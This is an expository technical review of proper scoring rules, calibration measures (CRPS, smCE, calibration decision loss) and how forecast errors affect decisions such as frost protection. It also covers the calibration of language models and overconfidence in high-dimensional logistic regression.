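On the mild night, the bound is loose mostly because of Pinsker's inequality, which is nearly exact for probabilities around 50% but poor for small ones. It allows the forecast to be wrong by 8.4 percentage points, when the actual error is 0.9, and this inflates the bound by a factor of 9.3. The proof adds a factor of 2 by allowing for an error in the cost of protection, which the grower knows exactly. The remaining factor of 1.8 arises because the proof uses the whole error, while regret depends only on the 0.5 points between the threshold and the true probability.

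This bound guarantees a regret below 1 only if the excess log loss is below 0.0000125. On the mild night, the forecast would have to be within about 0.05 percentage points of the truth to meet that condition, although any forecast above 0.5% would lead to the right decision.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model that learns the expected cost of each action from n examples. With squared error, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Log loss improves this to 1/n if the best policy has an expected cost close to zero, and they show that squared error cannot match this faster rate. With 10,000 examples, the two rates give 1/100 and 1/10,000, before constant factors.

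The improvement comes from replacing the general step in the proof with one that accounts for how small the expected costs are. This is encouraging for rare events, where even a large possible loss has a small expected value. But the result assumes that the family of models contains the true expected costs, so it does not cover models that are too small or have the wrong form.

### From single events to whole distributions

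The CRPS extends the same weighting to forecasts of a number, because it adds up Brier scores over every x. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and G(x) the true probability. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the same sum of Brier scores for averages over many forecasts. Inserting the threshold formula gives

excess CRPS = 2 ∫∫ R_t(F(x), G(x)) dt dx.

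Each grower is a point on a plane with the critical temperature x on one axis and the probability threshold t on the other. The crop dies at temperatures up to x, and the grower protects it when the probability of such temperatures exceeds t. The CRPS weights every point on this plane equally. The grower with a critical temperature of 0 °C and a loss of 200 is one point near its edge.

An error that matters to this grower can therefore have almost no effect on the CRPS. Suppose the forecast probabilities are 0.9 percentage points too low over a range of 2 °C around freezing, and correct elsewhere. This error adds 0.00016 °C to the CRPS. Shifting an otherwise perfect bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C by 0.1 °C adds 0.0014 °C, about nine times as much. If the true probability of frost is 1%, this shift changes the forecast probability of frost by only about 0.1 percentage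 points and does not change the grower's decision.

One can also group the decision makers by t. Each chooses a quantity in advance, pays t for each unit by which the outcome exceeds it, and pays 1 − t for each unit by which the outcome falls short. The best choice is the quantile at level t, the value that the outcome falls below with probability t. An identity from Ehm and colleagues that links probability forecasts to quantiles implies that the CRPS is twice the average of this cost over all t.

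A wind-farm operator who earns 1 per unit promised and pays a penalty of λ per unit of shortfall faces this problem with t = 1/λ, apart from a scale factor and a term that the decision doesn't affect. If λ is 4, the operator should promise the amount that production has a 25% chance of falling below. The CRPS of a power forecast therefore averages over operators with every possible linear penalty, and it suits any one of them better than it suits a grower who faces a rare, costly event.

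### Scoring rules with chosen weights

Developers who know roughly which decisions matter can change the weights, but the obvious method, weighting cases by their outcome, makes the score improper. Suppose they count nights with frost ten times as heavily as other nights. If the true probability of frost is 10%, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted Brier score is 53%. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) warns that scores also become improper when people evaluate forecasts only on cases where an extreme event occurred.

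The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem by applying the weight to the variable of integration:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which uses the score to compare an AI weather model with a physics-based one, recommends choosing w from the thresholds that users care about. For users who act only at temperatures above 40 °C, w is 1 above 40 °C and 0 below. This score is easy to compute from samples. One replaces every value below 40 °C with 40 °C, in both the forecast and the outcome, and calculates the ordinary CRPS.

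Weighting by temperature alone would not solve the problem for the grower with a loss of 200. It could restrict the score to temperatures near freezing, but the score would still weight all probability thresholds evenly there, so an error between 0.1% and 1% would hardly affect it. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes a quantile-weighted version that emphasises parts of the forecast distribution, and notes that developers could combine it with weights on the outcome. The combination would let them choose any region of the plane.

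For a single event, Flores and colleagues restrict the Brier score and log loss to a plausible range of thresholds. They were responding to medical statisticians who had objected that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would accept. To compute the restricted Brier score, one moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest end of the range and then takes the ordinary Brier score.

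Suppose the grower's loss is between 100 and 500, so the threshold is between 0.2% and 1%. The harmful forecast of 0.1% becomes 0.2%, and its excess score is 0.000064. The harmless forecast of 40% and the true probability of 50% both become 1%, so that forecast's excess score is zero. The restricted score now ranks the two errors correctly, even though the grower did not have to know the exact loss.

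Smooth weight functions are another option. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) weights each threshold t in proportion to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1) when scoring forecasts of whether an AI agent will complete its task. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. With α = 2 and β = 4, the weight is largest at a threshold of 25%.

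For forecasts near certainty, the shift towards low thresholds reduces the penalty for overconfidence about success, although the paper presents it as a way to penalise such overconfidence. This is because, at a low threshold, a missed success is penalised more heavily than a false expectation of success. If the weights add up to 1, an agent that is certain of success and fails gets a penalty of 1/3, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds gets 2/3. The Brier score, scaled in the same way, gives 1/2 in both cases.

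### When the relevant region moves with the forecast

A fixed weight works for the grower because the critical temperature and the probability threshold are the same every night. It works less well when the forecast determines which outcomes matter. Raeth and Ludwig make this argument about weights that depend only on the outcome. In their wind task, the operator chooses a promise a between 0 and full capacity, and has the cost

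c(a, y) = −a + λ · (shortfall of production below a)²,

where wind speed y determines production. The best promise is the one at which the expected shortfall equals 1/(2λ).

If λ = 5 and the forecast spreads production evenly between 0% and 40% of capacity, the best promise is about 28%, and the decision depends on the forecast probabilities of production levels below 28%. If the forecast instead spreads production evenly between 60% and 100%, the best promise is about 88%, and the probabilities of levels between 60% and 88% become important. A weight that emphasises low production would therefore help on calm days but underweight the levels that matter on windy days.

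The objection does not apply to every fixed weight. With a linear penalty, the operator always needs the same quantile of production, even though its value changes daily, so a fixed weight on that quantile level reproduces the operator's cost exactly. This fails with the squared penalty, because the best promise depends on the size of possible shortfalls as well as their probability. Raeth and Ludwig respond by putting the decision's cost into the training loss, so that the emphasis changes with the chosen action.

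### Two weather models with similar scores

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* gives an idea of how large these effects are in practice. Raeth and Ludwig compared the European Centre's ensemble with a diffusion model, ArchesWeatherGen, on tasks in frost protection, heat protection and wind power in Europe. They used 50 samples per forecast from each model for 2021, up to 15 days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid.

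In the frost task, plants die below a critical temperature, are safe from 3 °C above it, and suffer partial damage in between. Raeth and Ludwig varied the critical temperature from −4 °C to 4 °C, and also varied the cost of missed protection relative to that of needless protection. The models' CRPS values were particularly similar 15 days ahead, but the decision results at that range differed widely between tasks:

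| Frost task, 15 days ahead | Best result for ArchesWeatherGen | Worst result for ArchesWeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature | low | high |
| Cost gap, relative to the ensemble | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% larger |
| Incurred cost, relative to the ensemble | up to 15% lower | up to 11% higher |

The incurred costs are stronger evidence than the per-case cost gap, which can make an overconfident model look better than it is. They confirm that the model that was better for a hardy crop was worse for a sensitive one. The CRPS can hide such a reversal because it integrates over all temperatures, so an advantage at some temperatures can offset a disadvantage at others.

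A tendency to forecast too warm or too cold could also favour one model in some tasks. Raeth and Ludwig consider this unlikely to be the main cause because they found no systematic bias at the relevant lead times, and differences in the cost gap remained when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

The heat task used critical temperatures from 30 °C to 38 °C. The models again had similar CRPS values, but at high critical temperatures and 10 days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen's cost gap was up to 18% smaller and its costs were up to 9% lower. Its advantage was larger in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At a critical temperature of 36 °C, many places in central Europe showed no difference, because it never became hot enough there for either model's forecasts to trigger a recommendation to protect.

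In the wind task, the operator either promised one of ten power levels or switched off the turbines, and paid a linear penalty for any shortfall. The two models differed little in CRPS or decision results, and ArchesWeatherGen had slightly lower costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the rankings stayed close because this task requires decisions across the whole range of wind speeds and treats errors similarly throughout. The quantile form of the CRPS supports this explanation, since a linear shortfall penalty is one of the losses that the CRPS averages. The match is approximate because the study computed the CRPS for wind speed, while the operator's cost depends on power.

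The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for such decisions and invented plausible ones, so the results do not measure what any actual farmer or city would have saved. A single year contains few independent spells of extreme heat or late frost. Raeth and Ludwig also evaluated the European Centre's ensemble against the Centre's own analysis, but ArchesWeatherGen against the ERA5 reanalysis. Where those records disagree near a critical temperature, part of the apparent difference between the models may come from the records.

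## When a local minimum of the loss is calibrated, and what that guarantees

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is nearly calibrated exactly when no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. A model can meet this condition very far from the global minimum of the loss, as does one that always forecasts the overall frequency of frost. The paper's result is subtler than a common explanation it is often cited for, that models are miscalibrated because training stops at a local minimum instead of the global one.

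A model at a local minimum of the loss can still be calibrated. That depends on whether training could have made the adjustments that would lower the loss. Near-calibration in this sense still protects decision makers less than one might expect.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Post-processing a model means replacing every forecast p with κ(p), where κ is the same function for all inputs. Błasiok and colleagues start from the fact that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its expected score. As before, let r(p) be the actual frequency of the event among cases with forecast p. Forecasting r(p) for those cases gives a lower expected score than any other forecast, so post-processing can improve the score exactly when r(p) differs from p for some forecast the model makes.

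A decision tree sorts inputs into groups and gives each group a probability. Training can adjust these probabilities, so a tree whose probabilities minimize the training loss for its groups is calibrated on its training data, no matter how badly it chose the groups.

A neural network cannot easily apply an arbitrary function to its outputs, because the function might jump up and down between nearly identical forecasts. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth adjustments. They replace p with p + η(p), where the slope of η stays between −1 and 1 and the result stays between 0 and 1. For the Brier score, the post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can gain:

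gap = E[(y − p)²] − the lowest value of E[(y − p − η(p))²].

The smooth calibration error, or smCE, measures how strongly the model's errors follow a smooth pattern in its forecasts:

smCE = the largest value of E[(y − p) · η(p)],

where η now takes values between −1 and 1, again with a slope between −1 and 1. If every forecast is 5 percentage points too low, for example, the best choice is η = 1 everywhere, and the smCE is 0.05. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

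The main theorem connects the two quantities:

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 · smCE.

To prove it, expand the square. Adding η(p) to the forecast lowers the Brier score by

2E[(y − p)η(p)] − E[η(p)²].

The first term is at most 2 · smCE and the second can only reduce the gain, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take any η that the definition of smCE allows and let β = E[(y − p)η(p)]. Now add only βη(p) to the forecast. The gain is 2β² − β²E[η(p)²], which is at least β² because η never exceeds 1 in size. Choosing η to make β as large as possible gives smCE². (If the new forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end only improves the score.)

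Neither bound can be tightened in general. A model that forecasts 60% for a fair coin has an smCE of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which equals the lower bound, the square of the smCE. A model that forecasts 49% for events that never happen and 51% for events that always do has an smCE of 0.0049 and a gap of 0.0097, which nearly equals the upper bound.

For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues apply the adjustment to the logit, t = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the number a network computes just before converting it to a probability. They let η(t) have a slope of at most 1 and a size of at most 4. The theorem becomes

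2s² ≤ gap ≤ 4s,

where s is a version of the smCE that uses functions of the logit with a slope of at most 1/4. The ordinary smCE is never larger than s, so it is at most √(gap/2).

The change to logits is necessary because log loss heavily penalizes wrong forecasts near 0 and 1. Suppose a model's forecasts are almost 0 for events with a probability of 10% and almost 1 for events with a probability of 90%. Its smCE is about 0.05, but a small adjustment of the probabilities could lower the log loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

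### Why a zero gradient is not enough

Optimisers look for a point where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss, so the gradient is zero. A small post-processing gap is a different condition, as expanding the square shows. Adding a tiny multiple of η(p) to the forecasts lowers the Brier score at a rate of 2E[(y − p)η(p)], so the smCE is half the fastest rate at which any smooth adjustment of the outputs can lower the score. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) studies this link to the functional gradient, which describes how the loss responds to changes in the model's outputs rather than its parameters.

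A zero gradient in parameter space only means that the errors have no correlation with the changes that the parameters can produce:

E[(y − p) · ∂p/∂θ] = 0 for every parameter θ.

If no small change in the parameters has the same effect as adding η(p), the errors can still follow the pattern η. For example, networks with a linear last layer are guaranteed to have errors that are uncorrelated with their forecasts, which rules out the pattern η(p) = p but leaves many others possible.

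Logistic regression forecasts p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)), so its logit is a straight line in x. Minimising the log loss ensures only that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with x, which does not guarantee calibration. The user guide of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, nevertheless described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it minimises log loss.

Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with two overlapping uniform distributions. Suppose x measures how cold the evening is, and frost follows on half of all nights. x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 on nights without frost, and between −1 and 3 on nights with frost. By symmetry, the best intercept a is 0, and the best slope b is about 1.45.

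| Evening measurement x | True probability of frost | Forecast of the best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 0% | 1% to 19% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 81% to 99% |

Frost follows half of the 75% forecasts and all of the 85% forecasts. The log loss of a logistic regression has no local minimum other than the global one, so poor optimisation did not cause this miscalibration. The model family also includes a constant forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but has a log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best logistic regression and 0.35 for the true probabilities. In this example, lowering a strictly proper loss moves the model from a calibrated forecast to a miscalibrated one.

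Because of the miscalibration, a grower with a threshold of 10% would protect needlessly on about 6% of all nights, even though frost is impossible on those nights. Relabelling would prevent this by replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of frost. It would recover the true probabilities exactly, since each value of x leads to a different forecast, but no logistic regression can represent the relabelled model.

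The smCE understates this failure. It is only about 0.012, although the forecasts differ from the actual frequencies by 12 percentage points on average. Forecasts of 80% are 30 points too high and forecasts of 82% are 18 points too low, and a function with a slope of at most 1 cannot change enough between 80% and 82% to match both errors.

### Why depth and large datasets help

Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can represent a smooth adjustment of its logit with a few extra layers before the final conversion to a probability. If a network had a large post-processing gap, its developers could lower the loss noticeably by adding those layers and continuing to train. Błasiok and colleagues argue that state-of-the-art networks are unlikely to have such an easy improvement left.

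They prove a version of this argument for training that minimises the expected Brier score plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity, such as a layer. If the family of models includes every smooth post-processing of its members, and each post-processing adds at most one unit of complexity, then the best model has a gap of at most λ. Otherwise, post-processing would reduce the expected Brier score by more than it increased the penalty. The best model's smCE is therefore at most √λ. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) also uses the gap on logits to bound the smCE, for training that penalises the squared size of the parameters.

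Both results concern models that minimise the penalised loss. For networks trained in the usual way, with many small random steps, the argument is a conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that smoothly adjusting the outputs may be a simple update for a deep network, one that training would find before it stops.

Large datasets help because calibration depends on the loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on the training examples. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so adjusting their predictions could barely lower the training loss. A simple adjustment could still lower the loss on new images, and these classifiers were poorly calibrated. With a massive dataset, the two losses are almost the same, so if no simple adjustment can lower the training loss much, none can lower the loss on new cases much either.

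Calibration also depends on when developers stop training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often care about the error rate instead, and continue training while the held-out loss gets worse. This may explain why some classifiers are severely overconfident and others are not.

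### A nearly calibrated forecast that is wrong every day

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) uses an example to show that nearly calibrated forecasts can still lead to bad decisions. A model forecasts a 50.01% chance of rain on days that turn out dry and 49.99% on days that turn out wet, with equal numbers of each. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

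The smCE of this model is 0.00005, and its post-processing gap is about 0.0001, because the best smooth adjustment can only move both forecasts to 50%. So a developer who has checked that no smooth post-processing improves the Brier score by more than about 0.0001 could still have a model that is wrong every day for some user. A steep function that replaced the two forecasts with 0% and 100% would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0, but the definition of the gap excludes it.

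The conflict arises because a small change in forecasts changes the smCE only slightly but can flip a decision if a forecast crosses a threshold. The calibration decision loss (CDL) accounts for these flips. It is the largest calibration regret (the payoff lost by acting on p instead of r(p)) of any decision maker whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The umbrella carrier, who loses 1 for each wrong choice, has a regret of 1, so the CDL is at its maximum.

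The CDL is closely related to the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average of |r(p) − p|. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, quote the relation

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

The upper bound holds because, as in the bound for log loss, regret is at most twice the error in the probabilities. In the umbrella example the ECE is 0.5001, so the upper bound is almost exact.

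### How much decision loss a small gap allows

If the frequencies change gradually with the forecast, a small gap limits how much anyone with bounded payoffs can lose from miscalibration. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their example, in which the frequency of rain drops from 100% to 0% between two almost identical forecasts, does not fit the idea of a model that ignores tiny differences. Suppose instead that the slope of r(p) − p stays between −1 and 1. Then replacing p with r(p) is a permitted adjustment, and it is also the best of all adjustments, so the gap equals the average of (r(p) − p)². The ECE is therefore at most √gap. For a gap of 0.0001, the ECE is at most 0.01 and the CDL at most 0.02.

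Even this may not help someone who faces a rare and very costly event. The grower with a loss of 200 has to multiply the CDL by 200 to return to the original units, so a CDL of 0.02 allows an average regret of 4 a night, four times the cost of protection.

When the frequencies might jump, users can protect themselves by adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. Hartline and colleagues follow a chain of bounds:

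1. A gap of 0.0001 means that the smCE is at most 0.01.
2. The average distance to the nearest calibrated forecast is at most twice the smCE, so it is at most 0.02.
3. After adding suitable noise, the decision loss is at most of order √0.02, or about 0.14.

The last step omits a constant. With the explicit constants that Hartline and colleagues prove, the bound at this distance is about 1.1, which is uninformative because the losses cannot exceed 1.

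Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, give an argument that leads to a more useful number. They add noise drawn evenly from −σ to σ. The decision maker's action may still jump at a threshold, but its average over the noise changes gradually with the original forecast. The smCE limits the harm from errors that follow any gradual pattern, so it now limits the harm to the decision maker as well. A larger σ makes the pattern smoother, but also moves the forecasts further from their original values. For costs between 0 and 1, the argument gives

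CDL of the noisy forecasts ≤ σ + 2 · smCE/σ.

The best σ is √(2 · smCE). If smCE is 0.01, σ is 0.14 and the bound is 0.28. Rounding each forecast to a grid with spacing 2σ and a random starting point has the same effect as adding the noise, and may be easier to explain to users.

No method that uses only the forecasts can improve on the square-root rate. Hartline and colleagues construct forecasts at a distance ε from calibration for which, under every such method, some decision maker loses at least √ε/2 compared with using a nearby calibrated forecast. When ε = 0.02, this lower bound is about 0.07.

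The bound compares the noisy forecasts with their best relabelling, so it does not count the information that the noise destroys. With σ = 0.01, the umbrella carrier makes the wrong choice on 50.5% of days, compared with 100% without noise. The best relabelling of the noisy forecasts would reduce this to 49.5%, so the calibration regret is only 0.01. But anyone with a record of past outcomes could see that the original forecasts had the two kinds of day reversed, correct for this, and never be wrong. Adding noise is therefore a precaution for users without such a record, and users who have one should recalibrate first.

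### What a test set can reveal

No finite test set lets developers measure the CDL directly. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, each forecast value occurs only once, so the best relabelling in hindsight changes each forecast to its outcome, 0 or 1. This lowers the Brier score by at least 1/9. The model therefore appears to have a large CDL at any sample size, even though its true CDL is zero.

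One solution is to compare the model only with simple relabellings. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, determine which kinds of relabelling make the decision loss measurable. Requiring the relabelling to be smooth is not enough, because a smooth function can stay very close to 50% while falling just above it for some forecasts and just below it for others, in any pattern. For a decision maker with a threshold of 50%, such a function can assign any action to any case. The smCE avoids this problem because a tiny adjustment to the forecasts changes it only slightly.

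Non-decreasing relabellings allow reliable measurement with a moderate sample and an efficient algorithm. So do relabellings that rise and fall, as long as the forecasts they map above any given level form at most a fixed number of intervals.

Isotonic regression starts from the observed frequency for each forecast and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher forecast has a lower frequency. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this single relabelling does as well as the best non-decreasing relabelling under every bounded proper scoring rule. A developer can therefore recalibrate without knowing the users' costs. This is consistent with the good results that Perez-Lebel and colleagues had with isotonic regression.

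In the umbrella example, isotonic regression would merge the two forecasts into a constant 50%. The user would then be wrong on half the days instead of all of them. Removing the remaining errors requires a decreasing function, which isotonic regression cannot produce. In practice, few models rank cases in exactly the wrong order, so this limitation usually matters little.

Bairaktari and colleagues instead keep the comparison with every possible relabelling but change how users act on the forecast. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that make the rounded value equal the original on average. It then estimates the decision loss of the rounded forecasts, with m chosen so that the rounding error is about as large as that loss. If the SCDL is at most α, any user with payoffs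 between 0 and 1 who rounds forecasts the same way before acting has a calibration regret of at most 4α.

The table compares how fast the estimation error shrinks as the number T of observed outcomes grows.

| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Estimation error, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | low regret for everyone who trusts the forecasts | does not shrink |
| Square root of the smCE | low regret for everyone who adds noise | T^(−1/4) |
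| ECE of rounded forecasts | low regret for everyone who rounds | T^(−1/3) |
| Cutoff calibration error, computed over ranges of forecasts | low regret compared with non-decreasing relabellings | T^(−1/2) |
| SCDL | low regret for everyone who rounds | T^(−1/2) · log T for a calibrated model |

These rates alone do not make the SCDL the best choice for ordinary test sets. Because of the factor log T, its rate is better than that of the ECE of rounded forecasts only after about 24 million outcomes, if we ignore the unknown constants. The experiments are more encouraging, since the SCDL estimates varied least between samples in most settings. The SCDL also still tracked regret when the best relabelling was not monotone, whereas the cutoff calibration error did not.

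### Language models and the meaning of their answers

The link between calibration and easy improvements also applies to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in pretraining it learns to predict the next token of existing text by minimising log loss. Although pretraining does not explicitly teach it to estimate how likely its whole answer is to be right, Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with only this training are often calibrated about the meaning of their answers.

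They measure this by asking a model the same question 50 times and grouping the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

Their explanation has three steps, only one of which they prove in full. They show that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it cannot lower its log loss by adjusting the probability of all the answers in the largest group by an amount that depends on its confidence. For example, if a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by making every wording of its most likely answer a little less likely.

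A model must make this adjustment token by token, starting with the first, so it needs an estimate of its own confidence before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates throughout the answer, a small addition to it is enough to make the adjustment. They then assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, as Błasiok and colleagues conjecture for deep networks.

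The theory predicts that pretrained models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect this after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones.

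Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often. This fits the theory, because calibration only requires a model to predict what it will answer, not whether the answer is correct.

Many models further trained to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that the cause is training on preferences between pairs of answers, which does not use a proper scoring rule. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training.

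Step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration on the mathematics problems, even in pretrained models, which became underconfident. Their most common answer to the grade-school problems was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers. A possible explanation is that a model cannot reliably predict its final answer before working out the solution. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Models were better calibrated when these predictions were more accurate.

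The favourable results therefore cover the models that people use least, because most users talk to models that have been trained further, and do so through a chat interface. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but also raised the ECE by 13.1% and worsened the Brier score by 6.5%. Adding the standard chat format increased the ECE by a further 2.7%.

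Semantic calibration also supports only a narrow range of decisions, because it concerns only the probability of the most common answer. It is a form of confidence calibration, which is enough for users who either accept an answer or reject it at a fixed loss. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis may also need to know the probability of a less likely but more dangerous disease, and a semantically calibrated model can be badly wrong about that probability.

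## Limited data and limited capacity: two sources of error with different effects

A trained model can miss the true distribution because it was trained on too little data or because its family of distributions is misspecified, meaning that the family does not contain the true distribution. More data reduces errors from a small sample but cannot remove errors from misspecification. Training the model to minimize the cost of decisions helps much more with misspecification than with scarce data.

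### A rare event in a small sample

The grower from the earlier example pays 1 for protection and loses 200 in an unprotected frost, so the threshold for protecting is 0.5%. The true probability of frost is 1% every night, and the grower has records of 100 nights. The simplest model uses the frequency of frost in those records as its forecast.

The probability that the records contain no frost is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The forecast is then 0%, so the grower leaves the trees uncovered and pays an average of 2 a night instead of 1. If the records contain at least one frost, the forecast is at least 1% and the grower protects them. The expected regret is therefore about 0.37 a night. The expected excess Brier score is the variance of the observed frequency, 0.01 × 0.99/100, which is only about 0.0001.

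On 100 recorded nights without frost, a forecast of a 0% chance of frost has a log loss of zero, the best possible score. Log loss would penalise the same forecast heavily on a new night with frost, but the training data include no such night.

The forecast is unbiased, since its average over all the records the grower might have had is 1%, but the decision depends on which side of the threshold the forecast falls. Adding data does not steadily reduce the probability of a wrong decision. With 201 nights, a single frost gives a forecast of 0.498%, just below the threshold, so it takes at least two frosts to put the forecast above it. The probability of a wrong decision is then 40%, slightly higher than with 100 nights. With 1,000 nights it is still 7%.

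Choosing the action that would have cost least on the recorded nights fails in the same 37% of cases, because it amounts to the same rule as before. Without protection, the average cost on those nights is 200 times the observed frequency of frost, which exceeds 1 only if the frequency exceeds 0.5%.

A better model of the weather helps. Suppose the records include temperatures, and these follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The grower can then estimate its mean and standard deviation by maximum likelihood and calculate the probability of frost from them. The temperatures on mild nights now contribute to the estimate, and the probability of wrongly leaving the trees uncovered falls from 37% to about 13%. But if severe cold is more common than a Gaussian implies, the forecast probability of frost can be too low however many nights the grower records.

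### Why maximum likelihood is overconfident when there are many parameters

In the frost example, chance can make the forecast too high or too low. When a model has many parameters relative to its data, maximum likelihood predictably produces forecasts too close to 0% and 100%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that this overconfidence also occurs in a small, correct model with many more examples than parameters. The common explanation, that large neural networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, therefore doesn't cover every case.

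Bai and colleagues study logistic regression with d inputs, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The true probability of the event is σ(w·x), where w is a list of d weights and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so the model family contains the truth. The developer fits the weights to n examples by minimising log loss. As n and d grow together at a fixed, small ratio d/n, every forecast p above 50% is too high by about C·d/n, where C is a positive number that depends on p and on the size of the true weights. By symmetry, every forecast below 50% is too low.

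The cause is visible in an exact formula. Write ŵ for the estimated weights and θ for the angle between ŵ and w. Among cases with forecast p, the event happens with frequency

E[σ((‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · logit(p) + ‖w‖ · sin θ · Z)],

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Each estimated weight contains a random error, and together these errors usually make ŵ too long, which makes the forecast logits too large. They also turn ŵ away from w, so some of the variation in the forecasts is noise and the true logit is on average closer to zero. Finally, cases with the same forecast have different true logits. The curve σ flattens as it approaches 1, so averaging over these differences pulls the frequency further towards 50%.

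Suppose w has length 1 and a developer fits 100 weights to 2,000 examples. The estimated weight vector is about 16% longer than w and points about 25° away from it. After a forecast of 90%, the event happens about 84% of the time, and after a forecast of 8%, it happens about 14% of the time. If the event is frost and the grower's threshold for covering the trees is 10%, the grower will leave them uncovered after forecasts between about 5% and 10%, even though frost follows those forecasts more than 10% of the time.

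Classical statistical theory does not predict this effect because it assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grows. In that case, a forecast is about equally likely to be too high or too low. When there are fewer examples than parameters, some set of weights usually separates the training examples perfectly. Training can then keep lowering the log loss indefinitely by scaling up the weights, which pushes the forecasts toward 0% and 100%.

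Bai and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted models were overconfident at every sample size, more so with less data, and the results nearly matched the theory's predictions. They also trained a logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs from five classes of the CIFAR10 dataset, with 3,072 inputs per image. To rule out misspecification, they then replaced the real labels with labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, so the model family was correct. The regression was overconfident with both sets of labels, and more so with the simulated ones.

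Whether the fitted model is overconfident depends on the shape of σ. Bai and colleagues construct a curve that makes the model underconfident, but only for forecasts between about 50% and 51%. Any curve that flattens steadily above 50%, as the logistic curve does, leads to overconfidence throughout.

Developers can correct this kind of error without knowing anyone's costs. A penalty on the size of the weights usually reduces it, although the penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, derive an exact correction from the angle θ. For true weights of length 1, they replace the forecast with

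E[σ(cos θ · (ŵ·x)/‖ŵ‖ + sin θ · Z)].

This formula removes the excess length and averages over what the fitted weights leave uncertain. If ŵ is at right angles to w, it carries no information and every forecast becomes 50%. Li and Sur prove that the corrected forecasts are calibrated as n and d grow together, and that no other function of the model's logit has a lower expected log loss or Brier score. The angle depends on the unknown true weights, but developers can estimate it from the data if the inputs are Gaussian with known correlations.

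They may not need to. Platt scaling, a much older method, multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another, choosing both to minimise log loss on held-out data. Li and Sur show that, with enough held-out data, this gives the same correction for a curve σ that is almost identical to the logistic one.

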